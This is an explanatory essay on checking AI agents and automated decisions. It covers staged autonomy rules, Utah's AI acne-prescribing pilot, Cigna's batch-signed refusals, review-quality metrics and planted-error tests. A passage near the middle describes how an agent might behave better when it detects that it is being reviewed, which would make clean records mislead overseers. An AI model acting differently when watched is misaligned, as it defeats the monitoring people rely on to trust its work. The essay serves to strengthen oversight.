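Factories that can't inspect every item have long faced the same problem. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects. If the inspector checks 50 items and allows at most one defective item, a batch with 1% defects passes 91% of the time, one with 5% passes 28% of the time, and one with 10% passes 3% of the time. A larger sample can reduce both the share of good batches that fail and the share of bad ones that pass.

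Many factories also adopted the switching rules in a US military standard. If two out of five consecutive batches failed, the supplier moved to stricter inspection and needed five passes in a row to return to normal. After ten passes in a row, a supplier that met some other conditions could move to lighter inspection, which ended if a single batch failed.

A team could write a similar rule for an agent. For example, a person might approve every action until 300 in a row had no serious fault. The agent could then act alone while people checked one action in five, and any serious fault would bring back full approval. The team would record the date of each change, the number of checks and who signed it. A shortage of reviewers might still be the reason for the rule, but the agent's autonomy could not grow unannounced, as it seems to have done where silent approvals accumulated.

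Under such a rule, an agent that makes a serious mistake in one action in 100 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 actions without one. But if the count simply restarts after each mistake, the agent will reach 300 by luck after about 1,900 actions on average, so the team should find and fix the cause before restarting the count. Even a good agent that errs only once in 1,000 actions has a 26% chance of failing at the first attempt.

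A factory can hold back a batch until a sample passes inspection, and a software team can do the same with finished code. But when an agent's actions take effect immediately, reviewers who find a problem in a sample can only change what happens afterward.

Going back to full approval also requires enough reviewers. Ten reviewers who can each check four changes a day can cover 200 changes a day if they check one in five. If output grows to that level and a serious fault then triggers full review, the team needs 50 reviewers. Unless the agent's work can wait, managers will be tempted to ignore the rule that requires full review after a serious fault.

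### Utah's AI prescriber

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app. The system can't prescribe oral medicines, and fixed rules called hard stops block or refer some patients, for example those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

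The director of the state's AI office told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state is interested in such systems because "we have a shortage of workers." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval, signed by all parties, for changes to the pilot's safety protocol, so any expansion of autonomy under the agreement should be documented.

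Physicians check less as the pilot advances. This table shows the stages in the company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column uses the rule of three, assuming that each patient gets one prescription and that physicians notice every harmful one.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Harmful prescriptions still possible if they find none |
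|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance | Up to 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Up to 0.6% after 500 |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Up to 3% in a month with 1,000 prescriptions |

Accounts of the pilot's review schedule differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state and the company both describe weekly reviews and a monthly sample. It is also unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100. If they don't, the first two stages cover 600 patients, and an error rate of up to 0.5% would still be possible even if reviewers found no errors.

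If one prescription in 1,000 is harmful, there is only a 45% chance that any of 600 patients receives a harmful one, so the system would probably reach the third stage before physicians had seen a serious mistake.

In the third stage, 1,000 prescriptions a month would mean only 100 routine checks, and a clean month would rule out no more than the first stage did. Nine clean months would lower the limit to about 0.33%. There isn't time for many more than nine, because the first two stages last at least 12 weeks.

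Weekly patient check-ins can also reveal harm, as can physicians' review of every reported side effect. These checks are probably better than sampling at revealing a painful skin reaction, but less useful for harm that patients don't notice or don't connect with the treatment.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%.

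Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Two physicians may reasonably choose different creams, or both may approve a bad prescription. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, so some disagreements probably reflect ordinary differences of opinion. Doctronic also graded each disagreement by its risk to the patient. None of those reported in roughly the first three months was worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These grades are more informative than the agreement rate, because one dangerous prescription matters more than several debatable ones.

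The state also requires that the system miss no hard stops, such as pregnancy, before a pilot moves beyond full approval. The value of this requirement depends on how many patients should have triggered a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 should have, the system could catch all ten and still have an underlying miss rate of about a quarter. The state could test this more easily with invented cases than by waiting for enough pregnant patients to apply.

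Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot began, and the company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If both figures describe the same cases, clinicians disagreed with up to 400 recommendations, and the important question is how many of those recommendations would have harmed someone.

Physicians in the first stage also review a prescription that the AI has already written, so they may defer to it. The state could reduce this risk by having them choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

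Another Utah pilot, Legion's system for renewing psychiatric medicines, requires more checks. A physician must approve its first 250 renewals and review the next 1,000 after they are issued, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the physician found no errors, error rates of up to 1.2% and 0.3% would still be possible, about half of what Nolla's first two stages leave. Legion's system only continues treatment that a clinician started, while Nolla's starts new treatment, but a mistake with an antidepressant could do more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

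The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a severe adverse event in the pilot must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and that it also pauses the system's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every prescription. In a month with 1,000 prescriptions, this would raise the routine load from 100 reviews to 1,000, or to 2,000 if two physicians had to check each prescription. Nolla might not have enough physicians for this, but acne patients can usually wait for a prescription, so such a rule is easier to follow for this pilot than for most.

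Months before Nolla's pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of Nolla's third stage, in which no physician sees most prescriptions. By the standard in the ICO's draft guidance, those prescriptions would have no human involvement. The monthly sample can show how well the system prescribes, but it doesn't protect the patients outside the sample unless someone reports a problem.

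### When a clean record misleads

If people check one action in ten after it has happened, nine bad actions go unseen, on average, before a check lands on one, however rare bad actions are. If reviewers recognize only 13.6% of the bad actions they check, about 73 go unnoticed before they catch one. Someone may notice the damage sooner, but only after it has happened. That may be tolerable for clumsy file edits, but actions like deleting a customer database need a person's approval in advance, or a block. Utah applies a similar principle when it chooses pilot projects, demanding more evidence where a mistake would do greater harm or be harder to undo.

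An estimate can also go out of date. A team that makes 50 checks each working day needs 12 weeks to reach 3,000. If it replaces the agent's model every three months, the result will stop applying shortly after the team finishes. The new model may well be better on average but make rare mistakes that the old one never made. A cautious team would check more closely after each change of model, then less closely once the new model had built up its own record.

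The work can change even when the model doesn't. A random sample of Waymo's requests for help on ordinary days would not have shown what would happen when traffic lights went out across San Francisco. Gradual changes are hard to see in a small sample. If the share of bad prescriptions rose from 1% to 3%, a monthly sample of 100 prescriptions would have about a 20% chance of containing no more than one bad prescription.

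All of these calculations also assume that checking doesn't affect the behaviour it measures. That is true of inspecting bolts for strength, but an agent might behave better when it detects signs that people are reviewing its actions. Training that rewards an agent for passing review could teach it to take more care where review is likely, even if it has no plan to deceive. If such an agent made no mistakes under review but erred in 1% of its other actions, 3,000 clean checks would suggest an error rate of at most 0.1%.

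An agent may behave better when it expects to be checked. A staged pilot is especially vulnerable to this problem if the agent can tell which stage it is in, because teams grant it autonomy based on how it behaves while people check everything. Teams can reduce the risk by choosing which actions to check only after the agent has finished, and by keeping any sign of the current stage out of the material the agent reads. Neither precaution helps if the agent can guess from the task itself that someone will check its work.

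## How can anyone tell real review from nominal review?

Checking a sample of an agent's work reveals its mistakes only if the reviewers pay attention. Records often can't show whether they did, because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the case. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed more than 300,000 refusals to pay for tests and treatments, at a reported average of 1.2 seconds each. Time records can expose reviews that poor, but they can't show that a slower review is any good. A better test is to plant known errors among the real work and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with X-ray images of weapons. None of the main European and Californian rules on human review requires such a test.

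### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described how Cigna had met this requirement for more than a decade. Software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to company doctors, who signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

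The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna's internal records listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve care in advance. At that rate, the refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, or full-time work for about 60 doctors over the two months. Fewer doctors might have been enough, because advance approvals are probably harder to decide than a claim for a blood test.

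Cost explains this case better than a shortage of reviewers. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, which he considered inefficient. Before the system existed, Cigna paid many cheap claims without review, because reviewing them cost more than paying them.

Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and only matches codes, without AI. The 94% has no bearing on the quality of the doctors' reviews, because those claims never needed a doctor. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. But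 a doctor who only confirms that two codes don't match repeats the software's check. A doctor could have added to that check by reading the patient's history, but nobody opened the file containing it.

Patients sued Cigna, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of their case proceed. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not keep that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, and he dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*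 (2026), and the trial was set for November 2027.

State legislatures have moved faster, and at least seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026 (Becker's, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026). Washington's law lists what a human reviewer must examine before refusing care, including the patient's medical history (National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026). Maryland requires insurers to report each quarter how many refusals they issued and whether software was involved, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in refusals (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association.

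Washington's list would rule out signing refusals without opening the file. Maryland's reports could reveal a sudden jump in refusals, but an insurer that had rubber-stamped refusals at a steady rate for years would show no jump.

### Time per decision

Very short review times are good evidence of nominal review, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. An organisation can estimate the least time a competent person needs to read the material, then look into every decision made faster. Times above that minimum are much weaker evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a case, because software usually records how long the case was open, and the reviewer may have been away from the desk. If managers enforce a minimum, reviewers can meet it by opening a case and waiting.

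Cigna recorded times too, but its former doctors say it treated them as a maximum. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that reproduced most of the scores on the company's monthly dashboard:

> score = cases decided × minutes allotted per case / minutes worked

Under a formula that divides the time allotted for a case by the time spent on it, a doctor who spends six minutes on each four-minute case scores 67%. In 2020 Cigna told one of its doctors, Debby Day, to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. Day had been finding errors in the files. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. The formula gave Day no credit for finding such errors, and the time it took lowered her score. Cigna says the formula may be wrong, calls Day a disgruntled former employee, and denies using its dashboard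 to track doctors' speed.

### Share refused or changed

Claude Code users refuse about 3% of the commands they are asked to approve, which may reflect carelessness or good work. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 300 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 300, a refusal rate of 3%. A reviewer who refuses 300 commands at random has the same rate but stops only about nine of the bad ones.

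At Cigna, a high refusal rate was the warning sign. Two of its former doctors told Rucker and Armstrong that refusing was quicker than approving, because nurses had already drafted the reasons. Cigna says approving is quicker. An organisation therefore needs to know which answer takes its reviewers less effort before it can interpret their refusal rate.

A change in the refusal rate is more informative than its level. If the rate falls whenever the queue grows, while the agent and its tasks stay the same, reviewers are probably reading less. But reviewers could easily meet a target for refusals by rejecting harmless work or asking for trivial edits.

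Organisations can also count how many decisions are later overturned. Day asked how often Cigna's medical directors were overturned, and says nobody would tell her. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against its batch refusals. In another part of its business, about 80% of certain refusals were overturned, according to figures that a congressional committee chair put to the company and ProPublica reported. If appeals against the batch refusals had succeeded at the same rate, 15,000 of the 300,000 patients would have appealed and 12,000 would have won. Cigna could then have truthfully reported either that 4% of its refusals were overturned or that 80% of appeals succeeded.

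### Agreement between reviewers

When nearly everything gets approved, two reviewers will agree most of the time even if neither reads anything. If each refuses 3% of requests at random, they agree on 94%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random reviewers have a kappa of about zero. If they instead agreed on 98% of requests, with the same refusal rates, kappa would be about 0.66. A second reviewer should judge the item without seeing the first reviewer's answer, because otherwise the second may simply defer to the first.

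Two reviewers can have a high kappa and still make the same mistakes. One patient in ProPublica's report appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no documented deficiency before the test, even though the test found one. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. An organisation should therefore send some of its reviewed cases to someone who works elsewhere or follows a different procedure.

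### Age of the backlog

A short backlog may be a worse sign than a long one, which at least shows that reviewers can't keep up. If the ten reviewers in the earlier example receive 54 changes a day and no backlog forms, they are reading faster or letting some changes through unread, unless someone has added reviewer time or turned work away. Managers should ask why when output grows by a third and the backlog stays the same.

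The age of the oldest item in the review queue is harder to manipulate than the average wait, which falls when reviewers clear many easy items quickly. But a team can still lower that age overnight by approving everything older than a week.

### Share of actions no person saw

The share of an agent's actions that people see before they happen comes closest to measuring autonomy, and an organisation can usually calculate it from logs. The result depends heavily on which actions the organisation counts. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 agent actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox. If users had personally approved all 720, a report on approval requests would show that people saw 100% of them, even though people had seen only 7% of all the agent's actions before they happened.

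The number of unseen cases also depends on how "seen" is defined. A doctor had signed every one of Cigna's batch refusals, so officially none went unseen. If Cigna had counted a refusal as seen only when a doctor opened the file, nearly all of them would have been unseen. Even that count could miss some unread cases, because a doctor can open a file without reading it.

### Planted errors at airports

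Many airports test their baggage screeners during normal work with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the threat, then displays a message that the image was a test. Without planted images, an airport would have almost no data on how often its screeners catch threats, because real bombs are rare.

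Planted images can show whether a heavy workload weakens checking. In one study of airport checkpoints, the catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on, according to the research centre CASRA (2018). Records of finished bags would not have revealed the small initial drop. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that EU rules allow screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer periods.

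Planting targets may also help people find real ones, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the model of visual search described earlier, a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 should find about 21% of targets when one item in 1,000 is a target, and about 58% when planting raises that to one in 50. False alarms would rise too, from fewer than one to about 26 in every 10,000 harmless items. These figures assume that people adjust fully to how common targets are and can't tell planted targets from real ones.

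Airport screeners may sometimes be able to tell when a weapon image has been planted in an X-ray scan to test them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger write in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial, which could make threat image projection less effective. A screener who notices a badly pasted edge scores a hit without recognising the weapon, so the airport may overestimate how many real weapons its staff would find.

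Scoring individual screeners is harder than scoring a team. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling plenty of data and using a large, representative library of threats. It also recommends accounting for the difficulty of each image, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than one lying flat. Otherwise a good screener who happened to get hard images could score worse than a poor one who got easy images.

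### Planting errors in an agent's work

Anthropic already used this method once, in its trial with 1,053 testers. An employer could do the same during ordinary work:

1. Collect past actions that caused harm or nearly did, including subtle ones that reviewers missed.
2. Occasionally show one in place of a real request, disconnected from the system so that approving it does nothing.
3. Record the answer, tell the reviewer it was a test, and then show the real request.
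4. Report the catch rate together with the share of harmless requests refused.

Planting faults in code review needs more care, because a planted fault could be merged by accident and end up in the real code. The team would have to plant it in a copy of a change and block that copy from merging.

The main drawback of planting faulty changes is the time reviewers spend on them. If the ten-person team plants one a day, it uses 15 minutes of its ten daily hours of review, or 2.5%. After 20 working weeks it has 100 results. If reviewers caught 70, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. Each reviewer would have seen only about ten planted faults, too few to rank individuals. Catching seven of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Permission prompts take seconds to answer, so testing how people review them takes much less time.

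Planting errors to test reviewers can also do harm if they feel tricked, or if someone dismisses a real emergency as another test. Telling reviewers in advance that tests will occur, but not when, should reduce resentment. Immediate feedback on the tests also gives them practice at finding an agent's mistakes, which they rarely get when the agent is good.

A manager who wants a high catch rate can plant obvious errors, so someone outside the department being tested should choose them. Planted errors also can't measure how well reviewers find kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. Even so, they could show whether reviewers are still reading carefully, which the other measures leave open. At the company He and colleagues studied, silent approvals multiplied as the load on reviewers grew. A falling catch rate on planted errors would have shown that reviewers were reading less carefully,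 and a steady one would have suggested that the extra approvals were sound.

### What the law requires

Four rules illustrate how far legal standards go beyond the mere presence of a person:

| Rule | What it requires | What it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system that people are able to understand, override and stop | Whether they do so when they should |
| GDPR, Article 22 | With some exceptions, that significant decisions about people are not based solely on automated processing | Whether the person's decisions are any better |
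| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff who supervise a platform's decisions on users' complaints, which can't be solely automated | How closely the staff look |
| California's privacy regulations | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | How many errors the person catches |

Article 20(6) comes closest to requiring only that a person be present, though the person must be qualified. Article 14 mainly requires developers to design systems that people can oversee. It applies to systems for uses such as hiring from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups.

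The EU's Court of Justice strengthened Article 22 in December 2023. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It noted that the bank refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

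That reasoning is based on what determines the outcome rather than on the signature, much like the Californian judge's reasoning about Cigna's button. Regulators can apply it by measuring how often the final decision follows the machine's. But a person may often follow a machine because it is usually right, so this measure has the same weakness as a refusal rate.

California's definition of human involvement has the strictest requirements of the four for what the reviewer does. A reviewer who signed batches without reading them would fail it. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the state's rules on it. Businesses whose reviewers meet the definition are exempt, which gives businesses a strong incentive to say that theirs do. A regulator could test that claim with planted errors, but the definition doesn't require such a test.

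Some rules require tests of the AI's results rather than the human reviewers'. Washington's law requires periodic reviews of the accuracy of insurers' AI, and California's *SB 1120* requires health plans to review the outcomes of AI-driven decisions, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. An insurer with accurate software could pass such a review even if its doctors would never notice the software becoming inaccurate.

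### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and put that evidence to public review. Green compared what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, and that requiring oversight then does harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

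Cigna's history supports part of this. A former executive told ProPublica that some colleagues had doubted whether such fast refusals were legal, but the company's lawyers approved the idea. The doctors' signatures probably helped the system last more than a decade. But the promise of a doctor's decision also gave the patients their best legal argument. Without that promise, Cigna could have refused the same claims by software alone, and the court could not have objected to the button-pushing.

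Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too broad. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers when they worked with software, and intensive-care doctors gave fewer dangerous drug combinations once they saw only the alerts that mattered. Researchers measured the results in both cases, as Green proposes agencies do before they rely on human oversight. That proposal is more persuasive than his general claim. For a company with a coding agent, it would mean measuring what reviewers catch at their real workload before relying on them as a safeguard.

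In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where accounts of human error drew attention away from how the automation had shaped what the operators could see and do.

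One reply is that reviewers do share the responsibility, particularly professionals whose signature is supposed to show that they reviewed the file. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds knows that nobody has read the files. The blame also doesn't always fall on the person closest to the decision. ProPublica named three of Cigna's doctors and reported how many claims each had refused, but the patients sued the company, not the doctors.

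Elish's argument applies more strongly to a reviewer who can't control their workload. Day faced dismissal for working slowly, but if she had sped up and missed the injured hip, the mistake would have been recorded under her name. An organisation can assign blame more fairly by recording, next to each approval, how many items the reviewer had to decide that day and who set that number.
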